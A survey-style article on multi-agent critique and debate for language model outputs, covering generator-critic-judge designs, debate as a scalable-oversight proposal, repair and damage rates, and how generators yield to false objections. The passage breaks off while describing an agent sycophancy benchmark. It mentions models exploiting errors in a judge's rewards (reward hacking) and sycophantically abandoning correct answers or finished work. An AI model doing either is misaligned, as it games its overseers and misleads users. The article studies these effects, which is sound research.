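# Multi-agent critique and debate for language model outputs: rebuttal, adjudication and error propagation

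## What critique and debate systems are made of

Multi-agent critique and debate systems combine several large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One model writes an answer, others object to it or offer their own, and a rule determines which answer the system returns. An agent is a model together with its instructions, and all the agents may be copies of one model. Developers use these systems to make answers more accurate. AI safety researchers are also interested in them because a critic may help people, or weaker models, check work they could not reliably check alone.

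The generator (called the proposer, executor, author or Alice in some papers) writes the answer under discussion. The critic (also called the reviewer, auditor or Bob) examines that answer and raises objections. A judge, which can be a model or a person, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer stands. In peer debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no fixed roles. A rebuttal is a reply that defends an answer instead of changing it. Adjudication is any procedure that settles a disagreement, such as a judge's ruling or a vote.

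Suppose a generator is asked how many pencils a box holds if it contains 8 loose pencils and 4 packs of 5, and it correctly answers 28. A critic objects that it should have added 8 and 4 first and then multiplied by 5, which gives 60. If the generator must act on every objection, the final answer is 60. If it may refuse, it can reply that the loose pencils do not come in packs of five and keep 28, but it might not. If a judge decides instead, one that redoes the calculation returns 28, while one that accepts the objection without checking returns 60. If the critic is replaced by two peers who both made the same mistake about the packs, and the answer is decided by vote, 60 wins two to one.

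### The basic layouts

The plainest layout has a generator and a critic. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, uses a clean version of it on olympiad mathematics:

1. The generator receives a problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic receives the problem and the solution, never the reference answer, and returns ACCEPT or REJECT with a written critique.
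3. On ACCEPT, the solution is final. On REJECT, the generator receives its own solution and the critique, and writes one revision, which is final whatever it contains.

In the last step, the generator can return its answer unchanged, which lets it reject the critique without saying so. Not every system allows this. Researcher, a research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a mode called Critique in which one model plans the task, searches and drafts a report. A second model then reviews the draft for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, and writes the improved report itself. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) mentions no turn in which the drafting model could answer the review.

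Adding a judge takes the decision away from both parties. In the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested on programming and logic puzzles, the steps are these:

1. The generator receives the problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic receives both and records whether it agrees or disagrees.
3. Generator and critic argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches. They write simultaneously, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
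4. The judge, a weaker model than the debaters, receives the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

The judge here does not write its own answer. The critic may agree with the generator, whereas many earlier designs assigned each debater a side and made one of them defend a falsehood. To measure what the critic contributes, Elasky and colleagues also run the procedure without one. In this baseline, called consultancy, the generator argues for its answer unopposed.

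Peer debate drops the division of labour. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds:

1. Every agent receives the question and answers it alone.
2. Every agent receives the other agents' answers, reasoning included, with an instruction to use them in writing an updated answer.
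3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds, and a majority vote settles any disagreement that remains.

In one example, agents calculate the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first gets 225 by trial and error, while another gets the correct total, 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but makes a mistake with the emeralds and gets 560. After another exchange, it gets 595.

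Working systems combine these parts. In Council, Researcher's other mode, two models act as peers and write complete reports separately, but neither revises its report in response to the other's. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree and differ, and the user draws the conclusions.

The best overview of the designs is *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), which surveys 141 studies and 151 distinct designs. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% are hybrids, which usually seek agreement first and use a judge if that fails. Only 97 of the designs specify how the decision is made. Of those, 46.4% use a majority vote, 20.6% continue the discussion until the agents agree, and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments; the rest score, weight or average the answers. The meaning of "consensus"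 varies in this literature. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) reserves the word for cases where no agent disagrees with the proposed solution, and notes that almost every system also stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Motger and colleagues find that most designers use the same pattern, more out of convention than because they compared alternatives. Of the designs surveyed, 72.2% connect every agent to every other, 86.1% pass messages on unaltered, and 81.5% run the agents on the same underlying model. The survey's search ended in July 2025. The survey also excludes self-reflection by one model and one-way feedback between models, so its percentages largely leave out pipelines like Tanveer's.

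### Where the ideas came from

Debate began as a training proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which asked how people could supervise an AI system on tasks too complicated for them to judge directly. In the proposed zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, rather than every consideration.

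All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a question for experiment. The paper also derives formal guarantees for ideal players. In its one small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Language models of the time could not sustain such a dialogue. Four years later Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), trained models on its component tasks of answering a question about a text, criticising an answer, and revising the answer using a critique. In one example, the question is where a story is set, and the first answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer places the kingdom in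 Minecraft. Human evaluators who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than evaluators without them. Large models, but not small ones, could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries.

Peer debate followed in 2023. Du and colleagues reported that it raised ChatGPT's accuracy on arithmetic expressions from 67.0% to 81.8%, while a vote among separate answers reached 69.0%. They also reported that debates sometimes converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. In the same month, Liang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that a second agent is needed because a model that has settled on an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. In their design, an affirmative side debates a negative side that is told to disagree. A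 judge model ends the debate once it sees a solution, or extracts one when the rounds run out. On 200 arithmetic questions with a built-in trap, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. Elasky and colleagues classify this design as a discussion-and-vote method, but the judge makes it closer to the 2018 game.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer, review their own answers and answer again without outside help. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies that reported gains had used the known correct answers to stop revision as soon as the model was right, so a correct answer could not be changed to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose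 to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues also found that peer debate scored below a simple vote over the same number of responses.

The blanket verdict on unaided revision has not held up. Such revision can help a good deal or do harm, depending on the model, the task and the instruction. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) examined 29 openly available models and found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal inference test.

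### Improving an answer and producing a reward

Critique and debate serve two purposes, which are easy to confuse because the transcripts look alike. At answer time, the exchange produces an answer for a user, and it succeeds if that answer is right more often than the first draft. In training, it produces a reward, which is a score that reinforcement learning uses to make a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. Users of the trained model need never see a debate, and Irving and colleagues note that their own debate game can stop at test time once the agents have stated their answers.

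A judge's wrong ruling at answer time spoils one answer, but in training the model learns from it. Elasky and colleagues, who study the judge's verdict as a training label, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Training also pushes the model toward whatever the judge wrongly approves. Exploiting errors in a reward signal is known as reward hacking, and it can be called judge hacking when the errors are a judge's.

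How much this matters depends on where the reward comes from. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a weaker model as the judge and keeps it fixed while the debaters learn. This suits tasks with no answer key, but the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) avoids that problem by rewarding a model with +1 if its final answer matches a known solution and −1 if it doesn't, so it works only on tasks that already have solutions. It aims to train a model that reasons better alone and makes better use of other agents' answers in a debate.

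### What happens to an answer under criticism

Criticism can leave a right answer right, leave a wrong answer wrong, make a wrong answer right (repair), or make a right answer wrong (damage). Final accuracy counts preserved and repaired answers together, and even the change in accuracy gives only repairs minus damage. A system that repairs 50 answers and damages 50 therefore has the same score as one that never changes anything.

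Zhang supplies the counts for models revising their own answers:

| Model and test | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 1,189 | 31 | 27 | 72 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 533 | 0 | 0 | 786 | 0.0 |
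| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 |

The Phi and OLMo runs had almost the same net change, but Phi's answers switched between right and wrong 58 times, in a run where a length limit cut off the reasoning behind nearly half of the first answers. OLMo's answers never switched, because every verdict it gave was either to keep the answer or unclear, and unclear verdicts were counted as keeping it. Raw counts of damage also mislead. In the first two rows, Llama and DeepSeek each damaged 44 answers, which was 19.1% of the answers Llama had right and 4.2% of those DeepSeek had right.

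Two rates remove this ambiguity. The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × damage rate.

The small Llama model started at 17.4%, with a repair rate of 35.0% and a damage rate of 19.1%, and the formula reproduces its gain of 25.5 points. A model that started at 90% with the same two rates would lose about 14 points, and the break-even point is near 65%. Real models that start higher will have different rates, but the arithmetic explains why a revision step that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, fits this pattern. Self-correction by five models made 342 answers worse and improved 233, and the loss was largest on easy questions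 (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%). In 69.6% of the cases where the answer got worse, the main cause was a false criticism of a correct answer.

The same transitions can be counted when several agents debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports all four for ordinary peer debate on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam: 66.81% of answers stayed right, 14.85% went from right to wrong, 6.11% went from wrong to right and 12.23% stayed wrong. Accuracy therefore fell by almost nine points, although debate repaired about a third of the errors. Ordinary debate was the baseline for the paper's own method, so the figures are better evidence that debate can lower accuracy than of how often it does. When the group decides by majority vote, individual improvements may not change the result. If one of three agents changes from wrong to right while the other two stay wrong, individual accuracy rises but the outcome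 of the vote stays the same. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) finds that gains and losses can cancel out in the majority vote even when the agents have become individually more accurate.

The wrong-to-wrong transition includes both generators that ignored a sound objection and generators that replaced one error with another, which Tanveer counts separately as a miscorrection. Comparing only the first and last answers also hides any changes in between. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks and revises mathematical solutions in several steps, recorded 27 answers that it corrected and then made wrong again, and 16 that it made wrong and later corrected. In a start-to-end comparison, the 27 would be counted as wrong to wrong and the 16 as right to right.

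## When acting on a critic's objections raises accuracy

Repair and damage rates describe what a critic and a generator do together. A low damage rate could mean that the critic rarely rejects right answers, or that it often does and the generator ignores it. Splitting each rate in two separates these explanations. The split uses five quantities:

- *a*, the generator's accuracy before review
- *r*, the share of wrong answers that the critic catches
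- *s*, the share of those caught errors that the generator repairs
- *f*, the false-rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that the critic rejects
- *u*, the share of those false rejections that end in damage

The critic catches a share r of the wrong answers and the generator repairs a share s of the catch, so the repair rate is r·s. In the same way, the damage rate is f·u. Putting both into the formula for the change in accuracy gives

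change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r·s − a·f·u.

The formula is exact if answers change only after a rejection, because it is just a count. It applies to new problems only if the rates carry over to them.

Review raises accuracy when the repair rate divided by the damage rate exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the generator's initial accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this threshold rises steeply. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate when the generator starts at 75%, and more than 19 times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above about 5.3% causes a net loss even if the generator repairs every error.

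Reitich also shows how little we can infer about these rates from the totals. In Huang and colleagues' test of self-correction, GPT-4 had eight fewer right answers out of 200 after the first round. Nine answers had initially been wrong, so it repaired between 0 and 9 wrong answers and damaged between 8 and 17 right ones. Narrowing those ranges would require counting the answers that changed between right and wrong.

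### Three critics on the same solutions

Tanveer used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the generator, and it solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. Three critics then reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another family; and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can solve almost none of these problems. Because the solutions were identical, differences in the results come from the review stage.

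| Critic | Wrong answers caught (r) | Caught errors repaired (s) | Right answers rejected (f) | False rejections causing damage (u) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 18 of 52 | 3 of 18 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 52 | none to count | 52% |

For self-review, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.854 × 0.220 − 0.52 × 0.346 × 0.167, or 9 points gained and 3 lost, a net gain of 6 points. For gpt-oss-20b, it gives 0.48 × 0.563 × 0.444 − 0, a net gain of 12 points.

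Self-review caught 85% of the errors, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, but led to fewer repairs. After 23 of self-review's 41 valid rejections, the generator replaced one wrong answer with another, and after 9 it changed nothing. Self-review also rejected 35% of the right answers. In one case, the generator had correctly counted 17 distinct circles in a geometry problem. The critic cited a theorem about nine points on a circle to argue that the count must be smaller, and the generator changed its answer to 7.

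The 12-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.0005). The 6-point gain from self-review is not (p = 0.146), and neither is the difference in final accuracy between the two critics (p = 0.238). The evidence is strongest for the difference in false rejections. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened. Llama accepted nearly every answer, so it changed none of them, but it doubled the number of tokens used.

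A critic's record at catching errors is therefore a poor guide to its value. It is also the easiest thing to measure, because researchers can plant errors and count how many the critic finds. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, and it caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. That count measures r but leaves out invented bugs, which are objections to working code and so equivalent to false rejections.

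### What revision inertia hides

Self-review damaged only three answers because the generator returned its right answer unchanged after 15 of the critic's 18 false rejections. Tanveer calls this tendency revision inertia and warns that it can make a bad critic look safe. All three times the generator acted on a false rejection, its new answer was wrong. If it had acted on all 18 with the same result, u would have been 1 and accuracy would have ended at 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below the 52% without review.

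That calculation keeps the number of repairs at nine. A generator that revised after every rejection would also have revised the nine other wrong answers that the critic rightly rejected but the generator left unchanged. If it had repaired all nine, accuracy would have returned to 52%. At the success rate of the changes it did make to wrong answers, 9 in 32, it would have repaired two or three, and accuracy would have been about 45%. Revising after every rejection would therefore most likely have lowered accuracy, and at best left it unchanged. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, this matters far less, because acting on its one false rejection could have lowered accuracy by only one point.

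The generator changed its answer after 32 of 41 valid rejections (78%) but after only 3 of 18 false ones (17%). "Inertia" is therefore not quite the right word for its behavior, since a merely stubborn model would have ignored both kinds about equally often. Either the false critiques were less convincing or the generator was more confident in its right answers, but we can't determine which from these counts.

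Tanveer calls the study a pilot. It used one generator, one round of revision, and problems from one difficulty band with plain numbers as answers. To stay within a provider's limits, Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. Still, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances, which lowers the critic's measured recall and may have hidden some false rejections. The title attributes the results to the critic's capability, but the three critics also differ in model family, and only one was reviewing its own work, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

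### A rule for predicting whether debate helps

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, propose a condition that developers could check before adding a critic. By their rule, debate between a generator and a critic helps when

(1 − p_g)·p_c·p_r > p_g·(1 − p_c).

Here p_g is the generator's accuracy, p_c is the share of items that the critic judges correctly, and p_r is the chance that the generator produces a correct replacement after the critic catches an error. The left side represents wrong answers made correct, and the right side represents correct answers made wrong.

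Suppose the critic judges 80% of answers correctly and the generator can fix half of the errors it is shown. A generator that starts with 40 right answers out of 100 gains 60 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24 by fixing errors the critic catches and loses 40 × 0.2 = 8 by changing right answers the critic wrongly rejects, so its total rises to 56. With the same critic, a generator that starts with 80 right answers gains 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 and loses 80 × 0.2 = 16, so its total drops to 72.

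The inequality is a special case of the five-quantity formula, with a = p_g, r = p_c and f = 1 − p_c. If the generator accepts a share α of all objections, then s = α·p_r and u = α. The change in accuracy is then α times the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so α affects the size of the change but not its direction. When the generator can fix every caught error, p_r is 1 and the inequality reduces to p_c > p_g, which means the critic must be right more often than the generator.

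These substitutions assume that the critic is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, that the generator accepts valid and false objections at the same rate, and that every accepted false objection does damage. Tanveer's self-review violates the first two. The critic judged 85% of the wrong answers correctly but only 65% of the right ones, and the generator was far more likely to act on valid objections than on false ones. Overall, the critic was correct on 75 of 100 solutions, and the generator fixed 9 of the 32 wrong answers it changed. The left side is therefore 0.48 × 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.10 and the right side 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.13. The rule predicts a loss, but accuracy rose by 6 points. That rise could be chance, but the example shows how a selective generator can gain accuracy even when the rule predicts a loss. Selectivity varies a good deal, and in one of Parmar and colleagues' own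 set-ups, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with 95.3% of the critic's points.

### Detection improved and generation got worse

Parmar and colleagues tested debate on data cleaning, which means finding and fixing faults in tables. In the error detection task, the model had to list the faulty cells in 100 government tables with planted errors. They scored the lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cells that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty cells that the model flags) into a number between 0 and 1. With Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles, debate raised F1 from 0.191 to 0.465. A majority vote over five independent lists scored only 0.176, so extra attempts do not explain the gain.

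The improvement was much smaller for Qwen3 235B (0.150 to 0.226) and DeepSeek R1 (0.145 to 0.219). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.388 with debate, only 0.014 more than the 0.374 it scored alone with stricter formatting instructions. Its gain had seemed the largest because its original solo score was only 0.078, with unreadable output for 87 of the 100 tables.

Generating a cleaning workflow had the opposite result. In this task, the model writes a series of operations to apply to a table, and the score is the share of operations that refer to existing columns.

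| Model | Alone | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.871 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.796 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.912 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.800 | 0.645 |

None of these drops is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a separate comparison on 84 tasks found a significant drop for Claude, from 0.814 to 0.743. The average also doesn't show that debate widened the spread of scores. In the first experiment, debate raised the number of Claude's perfect workflows from 22 to 28 out of 50 but also raised the number of complete failures from zero to two. The accuracy of the cleaned cells barely changed (0.894 alone, 0.899 with debate) because the program that ran the workflows skipped operations it could not execute.

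The split between detection and generation does not always hold. Debate also helped Claude with the generation task of proposing corrected cell values, raising F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. Parmar and colleagues attribute this to the critic's ability to check each correction separately against the table. The critic cannot check missing values this way because the table does not contain them, and on that task debate made seven right answers wrong and corrected one wrong answer. Claude's workflow score did rise 5.3 points above its solo score when the critic could run code on the data and the generator acted only on cited evidence.

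Parmar and colleagues say their condition correctly predicts the direction of the effect for all nine task types, but the table behind this claim has ten rows. They apparently left out a task on which debate had no effect, which the table marks as "marginal".

A larger problem is that the table rates p_c only as "high" or "low", so readers can't calculate either side of the inequality. The same "high" rating covers tasks that require very different accuracy. For error detection in the government tables, where p_g is 0.19 and p_r is about 1, the critic needs to judge only a little over 19% of items correctly. For deciding whether two records describe the same entity, p_g is 0.98, and the critic must be right more than 98% of the time. The table lists this task as "barely" passing, which is a guess without a measured p_c. Five of the ten observed effects are also not statistically significant,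 so predicting their direction correctly is weak evidence.

Elsewhere the paper estimates p_c using proxies. For error detection, the proxy is the precision of the lists that the debate produced, which assumes part of the result it is supposed to predict. An appendix takes a fairer approach and scores each task from its description alone, for instance by whether the source table is enough to check an answer. Those scores also match the direction of all nine non-zero effects, but again most of the effects are small. The condition sensibly implies that a critic is worth adding when it can check the answers and the generator still makes plenty of fixable mistakes, but the evidence does not validate it as a formula.

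### After a valid objection

In Tanveer's experiment, most caught errors stayed wrong no matter which critic caught them. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) make this the central claim of *Detection Without Correction*. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, covering both peer debate and self-correction, they report that a model's revision is still wrong 53 to 94% of the time after it detects an error.

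The 53 to 94% range is less direct evidence about s than it appears, because it mixes wrong answers that stayed wrong with right answers that became wrong. The paper records a "detection" whenever an answer changes, whether or not anyone identified a mistake, so changes to right answers count too. It reports that these make up under 2% of all changes, but its own totals contradict this. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 answers, and about 43 of the changes ended right. If almost none of the rest had started right, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. Unreadable answers could account for part of the gap, but the paper kept them below 6%.

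Revision can raise accuracy even when most changed answers end up wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Of the 35 answers that Tanveer's generator changed after self-review, 26 (74%) ended up wrong, yet accuracy rose. When Nilayam and colleagues had copies of gpt-4.1 debate problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 84% of the changes ended up wrong while accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, a gain they attribute to voting among the agents. Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones, so their conclusion that more rounds cannot help while most changes end up wrong does not follow.

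An error can also survive because the generator never acts on the objection. In the self-correction runs of *MatSciBench*, of the answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were repeated and 28.1% were replaced with different wrong answers. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this step on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. It compares a pipeline of planner, solver and reviewer working in sequence with a group of three peers who discuss one shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

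In the pipeline, 86.1% of the reviewer's warnings identified a real error, compared with 64.4% in the peer group. But a useful critique changed the pipeline's answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the peer group, and led to a repair in 5.1% of cases, compared with 28.6%. Before any outside check of their answers, the pipeline solved 72.8% of the problems and the peer group solved 78.6%.

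Ignoring critics can also protect correct answers. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept it 92% of the time and the peers kept it 71% of the time. A design that makes critique easy to ignore lowers both s and u in the formula. The peers did better here because many first answers were wrong and good critiques were common, although the two designs also differ in what each agent sees and who must approve the answer. In a smaller replication with Gemma 3 27B, the peers again acted on useful critiques far more often (74.2% against 9.2%), but the overall ranking of the designs changed, so acting on criticism more often does not by itself make a system better.

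### Tasks where checking is easy

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained little from reviewing its own olympiad solutions, but it does much better at self-review on some other tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on satisfiability (SAT) problems, the BBEH collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A SAT problem asks for true and false values that make a logical formula true, which are hard to find but can be checked by substitution alone. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's transition counts, and the last column gives the starting accuracy above which the same rates would lower accuracy.

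| Task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | +22.2 | 99% |
| Olympiad problems (Tanveer) | 52.0% | 19% | 5.8% | +6.0 | 76% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | +5.2 | 49% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | +7.0 | 26% |

On SAT problems, the model corrected more than half of its errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so review would raise accuracy from nearly any starting level. On Humanity's Last Exam, it changed half of its right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose 7 points because so few of its initial answers were right. With accuracy that low, many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

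The instructions differed between tasks, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On SAT the model revised its answer directly, while on the other two tests it wrote a critique first. But the pattern also appears within BBEH. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each BBEH sub-task, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly).

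### Weak critics and misleading help

The requirement that a critic be more accurate than the generator (p_c > p_g) holds only under the assumptions behind it, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gains without meeting it. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of 60 AIME problems on its first attempt, while Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40.0%. When the larger model revised its solutions using the smaller one's criticism, its score rose to 75.0%, a gain of just two problems. With a critic about a quarter of its size, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, but gained only 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

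Tanveer's weakest critic, by contrast, was useless, and the difference between the two experimental setups helps explain why. Llama had to accept or reject each solution, and it accepted nearly all of them, so those solutions were never revised. Jin and colleagues let the generator revise every answer, which sets both r and f to 1, so the result depends only on s and u. A vague hint to recheck a condition can then be enough, if the generator knows how to use it. Some of the gain may not come from the critique, because their experiment has no condition in which the generator revises without one.

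To test the effect of bad critiques, Jin and colleagues took a critique that had turned a right answer wrong, when they could find one, and attached it to other answers to the same question. With four attempts per question on GPQA Diamond, at least one attempt was right for 68.2% of the questions, compared with 74.8% without any critique. On IFEval, scores were higher with these critiques than with none. These results are noisy, because with a single attempt there is only one critique to pick, so the best-critique and worst-critique conditions should score the same, but they scored 73.8% and 68.3% on IFEval.

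Reitich reports clearer evidence of harm, though the models in this experiment read another model's solutions rather than critiques. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, a much weaker model at this task. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 wrong answers, changed 10 right answers to wrong ones, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

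A programming experiment with the same two models separates the harm caused by revising from the harm caused by bad material. Reitich asked Llama to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and Llama broke 28 of them. When the request also included material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100.

Because these rates vary widely with the task and the models, Reitich suggests measuring them on problems with known answers and adding the extra step only where the formula predicts a gain. In the arithmetic experiment, rates from two batches of problems correctly predicted that Mistral's solutions would lower Llama's accuracy at every level of difficulty in a third batch. Leaving those solutions out avoided an average loss of 20 points. The estimates are less reliable when the mix of problems changes. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions and the new problems all had the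 same difficulty, predictions based on a single pair of rates for all problems missed the true accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points, but this was possible only because Reitich had generated the problems and knew how difficult each one was. On ordinary grade-school word problems, features such as question length barely helped to predict where a second model's choice between answers would do harm.

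## How generators respond when the critic is wrong

A generator can mishandle criticism by accepting a false objection or ignoring a valid one. Making it more or less likely to revise in response to all objections reduces one error but increases the other. Selectivity helps with both, and Tanveer's generator showed it despite its revision inertia, acting on valid objections far more often than on false ones.

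### The verdict and the reasons

An objection usually includes both a verdict that the answer is wrong and reasons for that verdict. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) used questions about cause and effect to test which of the two makes models abandon right answers. In one question, a character attributes an improvement to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The model is asked whether that explanation holds, and the right answer is no, because nobody can tell without a control group.

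The model answered once, received one of six messages, and answered again. Chang and Geng use the term "false flip" for a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Message after the first answer | GPT-4 Turbo: errors repaired | GPT-4 Turbo: false flips | GPT-5.2: errors repaired | GPT-5.2: false flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| "Incorrect", without reasons | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
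| "Incorrect", with a critique drawn from the benchmark's own explanation | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| "Incorrect", with a causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| Causal critique alone | 55.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| Equally detailed critique without causal content | 34.5% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the last three rows from the question and the model's reasoning, without knowing the right answer. These critiques flipped no right answers when they came without a verdict. The verdict alone flipped about 30% of right answers in both models. For GPT-4 Turbo, adding reasons to the verdict made it less harmful, perhaps because the model then had something specific to check.

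The verdict also helped GPT-4 Turbo repair more errors. The model initially answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. If every answer had received the causal critique alone, accuracy would have risen by 7 percentage points. Adding the verdict would have reduced that gain to less than 2 points (10.6 gained, 8.9 lost), and the verdict alone would have lowered accuracy by about 17 points. A critic that often reviews correct answers therefore does better to describe a possible flaw than to say the answer is wrong.

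Each false-flip rate rests on about 49 right answers, and the GPT-5.2 figures deserve less weight than the others. Between February and April 2026, GPT-5.2's error rate on the 1,360 questions rose from 3.7% to about 99% under the same prompt. At that rate, the April run would have had only ten or so right answers, far fewer than 49. Chang and Geng suspect a change in the service behind the model.

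An earlier test covered six models, with 20 correct answers for each. When asked "Are you sure?", four models kept all 20 answers, GPT-4 Turbo changed one and GPT-5.2 changed four. A model that changed none of its 20 answers could still have a true flip rate of up to about 14%. The same table gives false-flip rates of 0.5% and 8% for causal critiques, which are impossible with 20 answers.

The experiment also doesn't show how models respond to a persuasive false argument, because GPT-4o may have found little to object to when the first answer was right. Tanveer's critics, by contrast, always attached ACCEPT or REJECT to their critiques, so the word REJECT alone may have caused some of the damage there.

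### False accusations against finished work

Giving way matters more when the generator is an agent that edits files or runs services, because its mistakes take effect at once. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, has mostly scored what a model writes in reply. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured what agents do next. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six domains, including coding, server operations and banking. A run goes as follows:

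1. The agent takes over correct work along with saved evidence for it, or does the work itself and verifies it.
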